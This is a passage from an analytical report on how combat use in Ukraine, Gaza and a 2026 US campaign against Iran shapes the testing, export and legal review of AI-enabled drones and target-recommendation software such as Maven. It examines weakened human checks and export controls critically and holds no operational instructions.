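3. The crew flies it in combat, which produces footage and results.
4. Engineers fix the faults and retrain the software on the new data.
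5. The army orders more or drops the product, the enemy adapts, and units report new needs.

Developers can quickly update a system with data from combat. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new weapon. Its engineers then update every station remotely.

Foreign companies also test drones in Ukraine, where combat has exposed weaknesses that went unnoticed in their home markets. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies and did badly in Ukraine. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned in a new model, the X10D. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine, mostly for reconnaissance. Quantum Systems, a German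 company, began with a few donated drones in 2022 and had more than 500 there by early 2025.

Shield AI's trial shows how easily a test becomes an attack. In 2024 the American company's V-BAT reconnaissance drone first flew against seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian range. Ukrainian forces then sent it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air defence missile battery and relayed the coordinates for a rocket strike. Shield AI's engineers provided support in the field. Ukraine ordered more than 200 of the company's drones, although Shield AI could build only 120 a year at the time.

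Much of this activity now goes through Brave1, a defence technology agency that the Ukrainian government set up in April 2023. It gives grants to developers, arranges trials and puts companies in touch with military units. In July 2025 it announced Test in Ukraine, a scheme for foreign manufacturers. A company sends its product and trains Ukrainian users online, then receives a report on how the product performed at the front. This gives Ukraine early access to equipment it might want. The company gets evidence that no test range could provide, which can also help it sell abroad.

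Brave1 also runs an online market where units can spend points they earn for strikes recorded on video. This gives commanders a say in which drones the state buys and rewards the makers of drones that work. The videos also leave a record of attacks that investigators could use later. But a pilot who calls off an attack because the target might be a civilian earns no points.

In Russia, volunteers and private drone schools do some of the work that Brave1 does in Ukraine. The Molniya drone first appeared in combat in May 2024, and the state paid to mass-produce it after it had proved useful. In August 2024 the defence ministry created Rubicon, partly on the model of the volunteer groups. The unit fights and trains other drone crews.

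### Who gets the battlefield data

Image-recognition software needs footage with many examples of what it is supposed to find. OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit organisation, collects video from more than 15,000 drone crews. According to Kirichenko, it had gathered 2 million hours, or about 228 years, of video since 2022. Few countries outside the war have a comparable collection.

The defence ministry has its own labelled collection of footage, called the "universal military data set". A vetted company can ask for footage that matches its product's camera and flight altitude, then train its model inside the ministry's protected system without taking the data away. Quantum Systems planned to train its target-recognition software on Ukrainian data. In January 2026 Brave1 opened a similar service built with Palantir, an American data company, which began with images of aerial targets such as Shaheds.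 In March the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that allies could also train their models on Ukrainian data, and described a collection of millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. It is unclear how many foreign companies have used the data.

More data should make the software better at finding Russian equipment, but not necessarily at sparing civilians. The ministry keeps a separate set of images for testing models, and CSIS gives the example of a tank that is camouflaged, hidden in bushes or covered by a net. A lawyer reviewing the weapon would also want to know how often the model mistakes a farmer's van for a military one. Measuring such errors requires enough labelled images of vans, ambulances and wounded soldiers, and companies have less reason to pay for those than for a better hit rate. A model trained in eastern Ukraine may do worse in a country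 with different vehicles and clothing.

### Which checks survive this pace

As parties to Additional Protocol I, Ukraine and Russia must both review the legality of new weapons, but neither routinely publishes the results. Ukraine approved 140 drone systems and 33 ground robots for service in the first nine months of 2024, or nearly one every working day, but this approval process helps the army buy equipment faster and is not in itself a legal review. Software makes legal review harder because engineers may retrain a model soon after a lawyer has approved it. A state could require a new review whenever an update changes what a drone can attack, but Ukraine has no legal definition of an autonomous weapon on which to base such a rule.

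Ukraine also has no law that limits military AI. Bondar said in an interview quoted in AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* (2025) that the digital ministry had published only a white paper without legal force. In it, the ministry promises to comply with international law but also says that the government does not aim to limit military AI.

Rules inside units vary, and some have become looser. AI Frontiers reports that Ukraine has changed its drone training so that pilots treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats. Russian soldiers have worn civilian clothes and attacked in civilian vehicles, so a pilot who waits for certainty may let an assault through. But the change puts real civilians and wounded soldiers at greater risk. Illia, a soldier in Ukraine's National Guard, said guidance software sometimes locks on "regardless of whether it's a civilian vehicle or not". Some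 soldiers want stricter limits. Danylo, a drone pilot in a territorial defence brigade, told Kirichenko that software should help with targeting only after a person has identified the threat.

Operator approval has lasted best of the three. In 2025 CSIS found that Ukrainian forces had people decide whether to attack. This is a stronger check than the one officers described for Lavender, because the pilot can see what the drone is about to hit. But the picture may be poor, since many FPV drones still use cheap analogue video.

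CSIS also writes that operators can override the autonomous functions, but they can do so only while the link works, and the software is largely meant for when it fails. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. If jamming cuts the link at the start of that kilometre and a child then walks up to the targeted truck, nobody can stop the attack. The pilot therefore has to judge what could happen in the next half-minute as well as what is happening now, and a longer lock-on range makes that harder. This does not make terminal guidance unlawful, since artillery crews cannot recall a shell either. A rule could limit the time between the last human decision and impact, or require the drone to abort if it loses its original target.

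If a V2U has no modem, any human check has to happen before launch. Commanders can still choose the area and time of the attack and avoid places where civilians live. It is not publicly known whether Russian commanders do this. Ukraine's military intelligence service has publicly listed the parts it found in captured Russian weapons, and many of the processors come from American companies. The disclosure puts pressure on the suppliers, but it doesn't establish a legal objection to letting software choose the target.

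### Does self-defence justify looser rules?

Ukraine has a serious case for freedom to use AI. Russia invaded it and has far more soldiers. Replacing people with machines saves Ukrainian lives, and a rule that only Ukraine followed would help the invader. Bondar summed up the official attitude by saying that ethical questions are not Ukraine's first priority because it needs something efficient that can kill Russians. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country at war should balance survival, autonomy and ethics. Some analysts also expect AI to spare civilians. Treston Wheat of the consultancy Insight Forward told Kirichenko that AI will "absolutely reduce civilian casualties" because it processes information faster than people and distinguishes better between targets.

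Under international law, a state's right to fight does not change the rules on how it fights. The preamble to Additional Protocol I says that the rules protecting people in war apply whatever the origin of the conflict or the cause each side claims to fight for. If self-defence loosened those rules, almost every army could claim the exception, since almost every government says it is defending itself. Russia invoked self-defence under the UN Charter when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Russian violations do not release Ukraine from its duties to civilians, and the Protocol forbids reprisals against civilians. Most civilians near the front are Ukrainian, so looser rules would also endanger many of the people the army is defending.

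This reply does not refute all of Ukraine's argument. The law does not require a person to steer a drone until impact. If a pilot has identified a military target and jamming is about to cut the link, letting software finish the attack may be more accurate than the alternatives and no less lawful. Urgency can also justify shorter trials and faster purchasing, as long as someone still tests for errors that kill civilians. But it does not justify treating an unidentified van as a military target just because the enemy sometimes uses vans.

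## Whether combat use creates export demand

Foreign companies test drones in Ukraine partly because good results in combat help them sell elsewhere. If combat use increases sales, it could also spread the way crews operate these weapons to countries that have never debated those practices. Turkish, Israeli and Ukrainian exports all provide some evidence that combat use helps sales. But the TB2, the clearest commercial success of these wars, is a drone whose crew picks every target.

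### Why a war record helps a seller

A government that wants drones cannot easily find out how they will cope with jamming, bad weather or enemy missiles. Brochures are advertising, and the manufacturer usually knows in advance what a trial will involve. Combat tests the drones against an enemy who is trying to make them fail. Suppose a working fleet would be worth $100 million to a buyer and costs $60 million. If the buyer thinks it has a 50% chance of working, its expected value is $50 million and the purchase makes no sense. If war footage raises that chance to 80%, the expected value rises to $80 million and the buyer signs.

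Arms sellers market weapons as "combat-proven", and did so before the current interest in military AI. The Intercept (2015) reported that the Israeli drone maker BlueBird boasted of this. Eli Gold, who ran the Israeli arms company Meprolight, had said that after campaigns in Gaza "we see an increase in the number of customers from abroad". Start-ups now go from combat use to export pitches very quickly. *Israeli military tech start ups cash in on two years of war* (Rubin, 2026) describes Kela, which opened in 2024 with employees who were also serving as reservists. They built fibre-optic drone prototypes to get round jamming, rushed them to the front and pitched them to foreign armies.

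Nobody certifies the label "combat-proven", so a maker can use it without saying how strong the enemy was, how many drones failed or which functions the crew switched on. A drone with an autonomous mode could be called combat-proven even if its crews had only flown it manually.

Sales also pay for the next model. Baykar (2025), which makes the TB2, says it has financed all its own drone projects since 2003 and earned 83% of its revenue abroad. In April 2026 it demonstrated two new attack drones, the K2 and the Sivrisinek. OECD's *AI-Enabled Autonomous Kamikaze Drones Demonstrated in Turkey* (2026) lists autonomous swarm navigation, target detection and attack among their abilities. Income from the TB2, which people fly, is therefore probably helping to fund drones that need less human control. Buyers may trust the new models more because of the TB2's record, although that record is not evidence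 that they work.

### Türkiye: many buyers for the TB2

Baykar exported drones worth $1.8 billion in each of 2023 and 2024 and $2.2 billion in 2025, when exports made up 88% of its revenue, according to the Polish aviation magazine Altair. Türkiye's total defence exports grew from $4.4 billion in 2022 to $7.1 billion in 2024 and $10.05 billion in 2025, according to official figures in Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's defense, aviation exports cross $10B threshold in 2025*. Baykar accounted for about 22% of the 2025 total.

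Counts of countries buying Turkish drones vary by source. Baykar reports export contracts with 36 countries for the TB2 and 16 for the Akıncı, a larger armed drone. Crisis Group (2024), which tracks deliveries from open sources, found Turkish drones in at least 26 countries by December 2023, with seven more awaiting delivery. Baykar claimed 33 export customers at the time, so it was probably counting all signed contracts, including those awaiting delivery.

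The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, attributes this rise to "good press" from Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and to short delivery times. In 2022 six countries acquired military drones for the first time, and all six bought armed TB2s. Between 2018 and September 2023, China, Türkiye and the United States made a total of 69 sales of armed drones, of which Türkiye made 65%, China 26% and the United States 8%. An expert in War on the Rocks gives Türkiye 65% of the "global military drone market". This appears to be the CNAS figure, which excludes unarmed drones and sales by Israel and all other countries.

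It is much harder to say whether the Kargu-2's use in Libya helped to sell it. STM claims that 15 countries use the weapon, but dated orders are hard to find, so nobody can tell how many bought it after the UN report made it famous, or whether they wanted the autonomous mode.

### Israel: record sales, few of them drones

Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel Defense Exports Update* (2026) reports that Israeli companies signed defence export contracts worth $8.6 billion in 2020, $13.1 billion in 2023, $14.8 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025. The ministry says that exports have quadrupled in a decade, but its figures show them at 3.3 times the 2015 level.

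In the Israel Ministry of Defense's *All-Time Defense Export Record* (2026), officials attribute the latest record partly to "combat-proven performance". If the fighting in Gaza had created a large market for Israeli military AI, sales should have grown in the categories most likely to include AI. The ministry doesn't report AI separately, so the table adds up the three closest categories. Figures for earlier years come from the ministry's *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports: Over $12.5 Billion in 2022* (2023) and *Israel Sets New Record in Defense Exports: Over $14.7 Billion in 2024* (2025).

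| Category | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 25% ($3.1bn) | 1% ($0.1bn) | 4% ($0.8bn) |
| Intelligence, information and cyber | 6% ($0.8bn) | 4% ($0.6bn) | 2% ($0.4bn) |
| Command and communications | 6% ($0.8bn) | 2% ($0.3bn) | 7% ($1.3bn) |
| These three together | 37% ($4.6bn) | 7% ($1.0bn) | 13% ($2.5bn) |
| Missiles, rockets and air defence | 19% ($2.4bn) | 48% ($7.1bn) | 29% ($5.6bn) |

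The three categories most likely to contain AI shrank sharply after the war began, while missiles and air defence grew. This comparison is rough, partly because one large drone order can change a year's percentages. More than half of the 2025 total came from deals worth at least $100 million. The three categories also include ordinary radios and computers, while others, such as air defence and optical sensors, contain some AI. For 2025, 13% is a reasonable guess at the upper end of the AI-related share, though the true share could be higher. None of these figures identifies a sale of Lavender or the Gospel.

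Exports also grew for other reasons. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Amid Record-Breaking Defense Exports* (2026) says that an expanded German order for Arrow 3, which intercepts ballistic missiles, helped set the 2025 record. The Times of Israel's *Israeli arms sales break record for 5th year in row* reports that the ministry had also made export licences easier to get and considerably lengthened its list of permitted countries. Many governments were raising their defence budgets anyway.

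The evidence that combat use increased demand for Israeli loitering munitions comes more from expert judgement than from dated sales. CNAS writes that they gained significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully in 2020. JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds* reports that the CNAS dataset contains 22 Israeli transfers of such weapons between 1995 and 2023, compared with 17 by Iran, six by the United States and four by Poland. Because these totals cover the whole period, they don't show whether orders rose after the 2020 war. Azerbaijan had also been flying the Israeli Harop since at least 2016, so some buyers must have known about it already.

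### Ukraine: a war record before an export trade

Ukraine had the most combat experience of the three sellers but sold almost nothing abroad for most of the war, because its own army needed the weapons. On 12 February 2026 the head of its security council, Rustem Umerov, announced the first wartime export licences (Reuters, *Ukrainian arms producers receive first wartime export licences, Kyiv says*, 2026). The government wanted money to expand production. Manufacturers can make far more weapons than the state can afford to buy (Kyiv Independent, *More drones for Europe?*). Both facts help explain why Ukraine wants to export, but they don't show demand from foreign armies.

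In April President Volodymyr Zelenskyy opened arms exports through agreements called Drone Deals. *Ukraine says it will open arms exports with 'Drone Deals'* (Vakulina, 2026) reports that these will not be available to every country. *Exports under special supervision* (2026), by the Polish state research centre OSW, describes a system in which Kyiv supervises each export and puts the revenue back into defence production. Umerov expected profits of several billion dollars a year, but Baker McKenzie's *Controlled export of weapons from Ukraine* found that fewer than half of the country's more than 1,000 defence companies were ready to export.

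Foreign interest seems strongest in defence against drones. OSW reports that the conflict in the Gulf led more buyers to consider Ukrainian counter-drone systems. CBS News' *Ukraine ready to sign landmark drone defense deal with U.S., sources say* describes Ukrainian technology helping to protect American bases in the Middle East. Raufoglu reports in *US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation* that the United States has also signed a statement of intent that would let Ukraine send it combat drones for testing. If most of these sales are of interceptors, Ukraine will mainly export the kind of autonomy least likely to kill civilians.

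Several of the deals are not exports in the usual sense. The British and Ukrainian governments agreed in November 2026 to make Ukrainian long-range drones together, but Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Deep-Strike Drones to Be Manufactured in the UK* (2026) says these are for Ukraine's own forces. Later that month Ukraine discussed interceptors and joint ventures with Lithuania, and Ukraine's security council again said that its own forces came first (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine and Lithuania keep interceptor drones and joint ventures on their defense agenda*). Such agreements show that partners value Ukrainian designs and experience, but not yet that other armies have adopted Ukraine's rules on who approves a target.

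### Comparing Turkish and Chinese buyers

Turkish drone sales allow a rough test of whether combat use creates export demand, because China was selling similar armed drones to similar countries. The test compares the change in the number of countries buying Turkish drones after the wars of 2020 with the change for Chinese drones over the same period. Anything that affected both sellers equally, such as a general rise in demand for drones, should cancel out.

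*States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, covers each country's medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, which are large, reusable and flown remotely by crews, but not loitering munitions. The table counts a country once for each supplier, at the first sign that the supplier's drones had arrived. It excludes Azerbaijan, which fought in Nagorno-Karabakh.

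| Supplier | New buyers, October 2014 to September 2020 | New buyers, October 2020 to September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 2 | 26 | +24 |
| China | 10 | 5 | −5 |

The calculation is:

(26 − 2) − (5 − 10) = 24 + 5 = 29 buyers

These figures include only fairly clear cases. In seven other countries, it is uncertain whether Turkish drones arrived, what type they were or who controls them, and the same is true of Chinese drones in two countries. Counting all of these cases as post-2020 raises the result to 34. Drone Wars UK itself counts 32 countries that have received Turkish armed drones since the start of 2021, including eight that already had armed drones from elsewhere.

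The result would measure the effect of the 2020 wars only if Turkish and Chinese sales would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which they almost certainly would not have. Half of the ten earlier Chinese buyers date from about 2015, and CNAS places the peak of Chinese drone sales in 2014, so China may have been running out of new customers. Türkiye was only starting. Its army received its first TB2s in 2016, and Baykar completed about one every two months until 2017, according to Tearline's *The Rise of Turkey's Baykar Technologies, Part II*. At that rate, Baykar could not have supplied 26 countries, regardless of its reputation.

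The difference also double-counts any country that would have bought from China but chose Türkiye, because that decision adds one to the Turkish total and removes one from the Chinese total. The Turkish increase of 24 is therefore a safer ceiling for new buyers than the difference of 29. Chinese drones had also been used in combat, in Iraq, Nigeria and Yemen among other places, so the test at best compares the effect of a famous victory with that of years of less celebrated combat use.

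Price and politics could explain much of the demand that combat use does not. War on the Rocks attributes Türkiye's success to low prices, a combat record and few political conditions. *Understanding Partner Preferences in the Selection of Defense Capabilities*, a RAND study by Winn, McCulloch and colleagues (2026), examined eight purchases from non-American suppliers and describes buyers weighing cost, function, delivery time and other inducements. The United States also limited its own exports, leaving a gap in the market that CNAS thinks both China and Türkiye filled.

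Counting countries also ignores the size of each order. The Maldives, which bought three TB2s, counts as much as Poland, which bought 24. In Africa, Small Wars Journal records 587 Chinese drones in 20 countries and 291 Turkish ones. Those totals include years before 2020, so they are consistent with the recent Turkish surge, but they show that it is too simple to say Türkiye replaced China.

The timing of some purchases suggests that the wars created demand. In late 2020, for instance, reports circulated that a delegation from Kazakhstan had visited a Turkish drone base, and a year later Türkiye announced a contract to supply Kazakhstan with Anka drones. But other purchases fit this explanation badly. Ukraine's TB2s were rarely seen by August 2022, after Russia had shot down several, yet Albania signed a contract for TB2s that December, Romania and Kuwait followed in 2023, and Croatia in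 2024. Perhaps these buyers thought the TB2 was good enough against weaker opponents. Albania wanted it partly for police work and the Maldives for patrols at sea, while Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkmenistan and Kyrgyzstan may have bought it for prestige.

The wars of 2020 probably made the TB2 famous sooner and brought in buyers who would otherwise have waited. But the videos from Nagorno-Karabakh would have led to far fewer sales without the drone's low price, a factory able to make it and a government willing to license it.

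### When war costs a seller customers

Israel has lost some business because of its conduct in war. Spain cancelled a purchase of anti-tank missiles from an Israeli company's subsidiary in 2025, and Slovenia announced a ban on arms trade with Israel in both directions, as AP reported in 2026. More governments have restricted what they sell *to* Israel. Independent on Saturday's *Israeli war tech cashes in as bombs fall on Gaza* (2026) names Britain, Italy, Spain, Canada, Belgium and the Netherlands. Governments that restrict sales to Israel can still buy Israeli weapons. Semion Dukhan of Israel Weapon Industries told AP that some of the company's customers had publicly ruled out deals with Israel. He would not name them and has an interest in making boycotts look ineffective, so his claim may not be reliable.

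European demand may have weakened slightly in 2025. Europe accounted for 35% of Israel's contracts in 2023 (about $4.6 billion), 54% in 2024 (about $8.0 billion) and 36% in 2025 (about $6.9 billion). Sales to Europe therefore fell by roughly 13% in 2025, while sales everywhere else rose enough to bring the total to a record. Large contracts make any single year's figures unreliable, and Europe still bought about 50% more in 2025 than in 2023.

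Buyers sometimes cancel purchases for reasons unrelated to how an army fought. Serbia planned to buy TB2s but angrily dropped the deal because Türkiye had delivered the same drones to Kosovo. Using a drone can also lower a buyer's confidence in it as well as raise it, though manufacturers advertise only the successes. Jordan put its Chinese CH-4s up for sale, reportedly because it was unhappy with how they performed.

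Russia's record is the hardest to reconcile with the claim that combat use increases arms exports. Its army has used AI-guided drones on a large scale, yet the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) found that Russia's exports of major arms fell by 64% between 2016–20 and 2021–25. Sanctions and the army's own needs are likely causes, and the decline may have begun before the full-scale invasion. Any export demand created by Russia's use of weapons in the war did not outweigh these factors.

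Canada's ban on drone parts after the war in Nagorno-Karabakh gave Türkiye a reason to stop depending on them. Azerbaijan's TB2s reportedly carried a Canadian Wescam camera. By February 2022, Türkiye was fitting its own TB2s with a camera from the Turkish company Aselsan, according to Shephard Media. The ban may have delayed some aircraft, but Baykar kept gaining customers.

Civilian deaths caused by buyers have done little to stop further deliveries. Human Rights Watch published evidence in January 2024 that strikes by Burkina Faso's TB2s had killed many civilians, and by April the country had received at least two of the larger Akıncı drones. Ethiopia bought TB2s in 2021. By late February 2022, air strikes there had killed at least 304 civilians, according to a UN count cited by ProPublica, though TB2s did not cause all of these deaths. Local media reported a delivery of Akıncıs to Ethiopia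 in January 2024. None of these disputes was about whether a person or a program had picked the target, and it is hard to find a cancelled purchase for which that was the stated reason.

### What travels with a sale

A drone sale usually includes training and support as well as aircraft. Qatar's pilots trained for four months, and Baykar promised two years of further support and training. Croatia paid about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training. Poland has a multi-year contract for training, logistics and servicing, according to EurAsian Times' *The "Bayraktar Trap"*. The seller's staff may sometimes fly the drones too. Azerbaijan ordered its TB2s only a few months before it used them, so Drone Wars UK suspects that Turkish contractors operated them.

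Operating norms most plausibly spread from one army to another through training. Countries that buy the TB2 may adopt drone strikes much more readily than before, but their crews also learn a procedure in which a person selects the target. The spread of the TB2 has therefore normalized armed drones but not autonomous targeting.

The maker of a loitering munition with several modes decides which mode the software starts in and how many steps it takes to change it. Crews tend to keep the settings they trained on. If the drone starts in a mode that asks for approval before each attack, the buyer has to choose to remove that check, whereas a buyer whose drone starts by attacking whatever it recognises has to add one. Governments rarely publish sales contracts, so outsiders don't know whether any buyer of the Kargu or the Harop has specified who must approve a target.

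Software updates can change what a drone does years after delivery. In August 2023, an upgrade allowed France's American-made Reapers to fly from bases in France and over French territory. That change was harmless, but a seller could add target selection the same way. It could also remove a function that a buyer had misused, if the drone still needed the seller's software and the seller was willing to lose a customer.

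End-use conditions are a buyer's promises about where, how or against whom it will use a weapon. They could require a person to confirm every target, but sellers more often restrict resale or use against particular countries, and they struggle to check how the weapon is used in battle. A seller that competes by asking few questions is also unlikely to add conditions that its rivals don't impose.

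### What export controls leave out

Three international arrangements cover parts of this trade. The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, applies to eight classes of conventional weapon, including combat aircraft and missiles, and to their ammunition and parts. A party must refuse a sale if it knows the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases it must assess the risk of serious violations of international humanitarian law. Türkiye and Israel have signed the treaty but have not ratified it, so its licensing rules do not bind them.

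The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal agreement among 35 states, including Türkiye, to limit the spread of missiles and large drones. Members should normally refuse to export a drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The TB2, which carries about 150 kilograms, and the small Kargu are both well below that limit. The Akıncı can carry more than a tonne, so under the traditional interpretation Türkiye should almost never export it. But each member interprets the rules for itself. The United States adopted a looser interpretation for slower drones in July 2020, although CNAS found that the United States still rarely sold armed ones.

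The Wassenaar Arrangement has 42 members and covers conventional arms, as well as goods with both civilian and military uses. Its members share information about sales and agree on lists of items to control, but each government issues its own export licences. Türkiye, Ukraine, Russia and the United States are members, while Israel and China are not.

Both the missile regime and the Wassenaar lists cover some software. The Wassenaar lists include programs specially designed or modified for military equipment, but a general image-recognition model may fall outside them, and they exempt most software that is already public. A buyer can download such a model, train it on pictures of tanks and install it on a cheap drone that no list restricts. Even when a government controls the software, it may have approved the drone long before an update adds a new function.

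None of the three arrangements requires a buyer to keep a person in charge of choosing targets. Exporting governments could add that requirement through licences that list the functions a buyer may switch on and require new approval for any update that lets the drone select targets. These terms would be much easier to enforce while the maker still controls the updates than after the buyer can write its own.

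## How other armed forces copy wartime practice

An army that buys none of the weapons used in a war can still learn from it by studying the fighting, training with soldiers who took part, taking apart a captured drone or licensing the same software. It may copy a tool, such as a drone, or a procedure, such as who checks a target and for how long. It may also accept an argument that the conduct in the war was lawful or proper. Only accepting such an argument is direct evidence of a norm, because an army can copy an enemy's drone while condemning how the enemy used it.

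### Who can copy what

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz set out adoption-capacity theory, which holds that to adopt a new way of fighting, a force needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit. Aircraft carriers are a standard example. The Royal Navy invented them but at first used their aircraft mainly to spot targets for battleships, which dominated the service. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realised that carriers could strike on their own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed.

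Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). Training a model can require expensive computers, but the finished software is easy to copy. Technology with civilian uses also spreads faster, because companies develop it for their own reasons. Officers are less likely to resist a tool that doesn't threaten their careers. Project Maven, which then only sorted drone footage, did not threaten anyone's status. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously, was more disruptive, and the US military did not fund its production.

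For the systems in these wars, the theory suggests roughly this:

| What a force might copy | Money needed | Change to the organisation | Likely adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted FPV drones | Very little | Small | Almost any force, including armed groups |
| Terminal guidance | Little | Small; pilots need less training | Any force that can buy commercial chips |
| Target-recommendation software | A lot, for sensors, data and computing | Moderate | Rich states, and allies that share a supplier |
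| Drone forces on Ukraine's scale | A lot in total | Large | States at war or expecting one |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes a similar pattern in the US military. AI plays a growing role in decision support and intelligence analysis, but wider adoption could be harder, especially in physical autonomous systems.

The theory explains who can copy a system but not whether they will keep its human checks. Those checks may be the hardest part to copy. An army can license the software, but it needs trained analysts, lawyers and time to review each target properly. Horowitz also cites research on how the Irish Army, after independence, imitated more powerful armies even when this did not suit it. A small army might likewise want a targeting program for prestige but lack the staff to question its results.

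### Observers, exercises and captured drones

NATO and Ukraine opened a joint centre in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in February 2025 to turn Ukrainian experience into training and doctrine. National armies also have their own lessons-learned units. In an American example of their work, the Irregular Warfare Center's *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War* describes how Ukraine created a separate drone force, put drone operations into every level of its army and is trying to make flying a drone as basic a skill as shooting a rifle. Ukraine's annual production capacity grew from about 5,000 drones in 2022 to a projected 7 million in 2026. A foreign government could order more drones within months, but according to Horowitz, creating a new branch and changing training would take much longer.

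Joint training makes the lessons of the war in Ukraine harder to ignore. At Exercise Hedgehog in Estonia in May 2025, about ten Ukrainian drone operators played the enemy. The Wall Street Journal later reported that in half a day they "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles and made 30 other strikes. This gave NATO units good reasons to hide their vehicles and speed up their own attacks. An exercise scored by counting strikes probably gives crews much less practice in sparing civilians.

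British forces tested a prototype targeting system called ASGARD at the same exercise. According to Human Rights Watch, the government had announced it the previous October and said it could cut the time between finding a target and striking it from hours or days to minutes. A person remains involved in the decision, though officials have reportedly not ruled out more autonomy later. Ukraine and Israel have also sought faster strikes, but this is an old military aim, so ASGARD alone does not show that Britain copied either of them.

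Reverse engineering leaves clearer evidence because the copy looks like the original. American engineers modelled LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone, on Iran's Shahed-136. US forces first used it in combat in the 2026 war against Iran, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reported. Russia, by contrast, got its version of the Shahed through a transfer between partners. Iran supplied the design, according to The Cipher Brief, and Russia then built its own factories and improved the navigation and the warhead.

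Horowitz and Kahn, in *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, see the fighting there as evidence that lessons from Ukraine are shaping how other forces behave. They call the new style "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons. LUCAS fits that description well, but it is much weaker evidence about human control. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, has described LUCAS as designed to operate autonomously, but, as with the Kargu-2, that does not show that it picks its own targets. Engineers also cannot learn from a captured Shahed who approved its targets.

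Armed groups can copy the cheapest methods with commercial parts. In August 2025 Colombian officials said that a drone had attacked a police helicopter in Antioquia, where at least 12 officers died. President Gustavo Petro blamed dissidents from the FARC, a guerrilla army that made peace in 2016. It is unclear whether the attackers learned from Ukraine. A link to Ukraine is better documented in Syria. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 20 drone operators and 150 FPV drones to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the group that overthrew Bashar al-Assad that month.

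In an April article quoted by Perry World House (2026), Horowitz and Kahn wrote that commercial manufacturing, precision guidance and AI have "democratized" accurate attacks for both militaries and militant groups. The theory of how new weapons spread is less settled for militant groups. Horowitz measures how easily a group can change by its age, while critics in the academic forum H-Diplo/ISSF prefer its size. On either measure, a small, young group should take up cheap drones easily. Drones and the skill of flying them spread in Colombia and Syria, but neither case is good evidence that an armed group let software choose a target.

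### One supplier, several armies

Armies that share a supplier can end up with similar procedures without meaning to copy one another. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that NATO acquired a version of the Maven Smart System, the successor to Project Maven, from the American company Palantir in 2025. Other firms can connect their own products to it. Human Rights Watch mentions a Hadean planning tool that suggests courses of action, and NATO's Maven team saw it working with the system in November 2025.

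Armed forces that share software also share its default settings, much as buyers of the same exported drone do. If the screen offers an "approve" button beside each suggested target but no field for a second source of evidence, crews in several countries may stop checking a second source without being ordered to. Each government can still set its own approval rules, but NATO could not easily check that they did so. *NATO and Emerging Technologies* (2026) points out that the alliance has neither the capacity nor the mandate to monitor how members adopt technology or to enforce its standards.

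### AI targeting in the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, is the best test of whether the practice of using AI to recommend targets has spread beyond Gaza. US officials have spoken more openly about their use of AI in the campaign than Israeli officials did about Lavender. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that "advanced AI tools", which he did not name, helped his forces sort data in seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

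The next day the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described Maven at a Palantir conference. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, summarises the process:

1. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture.
2. A commander picks out a target on the screen.
3. The program identifies the unit best placed to strike it and proposes a route of attack and a weapon.
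4. The commander selects one of the options.

Maven has also included Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, since late 2024. Commanders can ask the combined system to list particular kinds of target, such as radar stations or senior commanders, in order of importance. Hvylya, citing the Washington Post, reported that the system suggested targets in Iran and supplied their coordinates. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) stresses that Claude is one part of a much larger system.

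| Question | Officials on the record | Press and expert reports | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Sorted data; Maven can match targets with units and weapons | Suggested and ranked targets, with Claude's help | How many suggestions officers rejected |
| Scale | More than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days | About 1,000 in the first 24 hours | How many targets the software found first |
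| Human check | People make the final decisions | Experts fear approval may become a formality | Time and evidence for each target |
| Errors | The White House said all targets were military | Strikes destroyed civilian buildings | The error rate and the software's part in it |

The total averages 342 targets a day (13,000 ÷ 38). Israel's pace in Gaza was similar, at about 314 a day (22,000 targets in roughly the first ten weeks), although the two armies may count targets differently. The first day's total is less informative because planners had presumably prepared many of those targets before the war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts that total at ten times what was possible before Maven.

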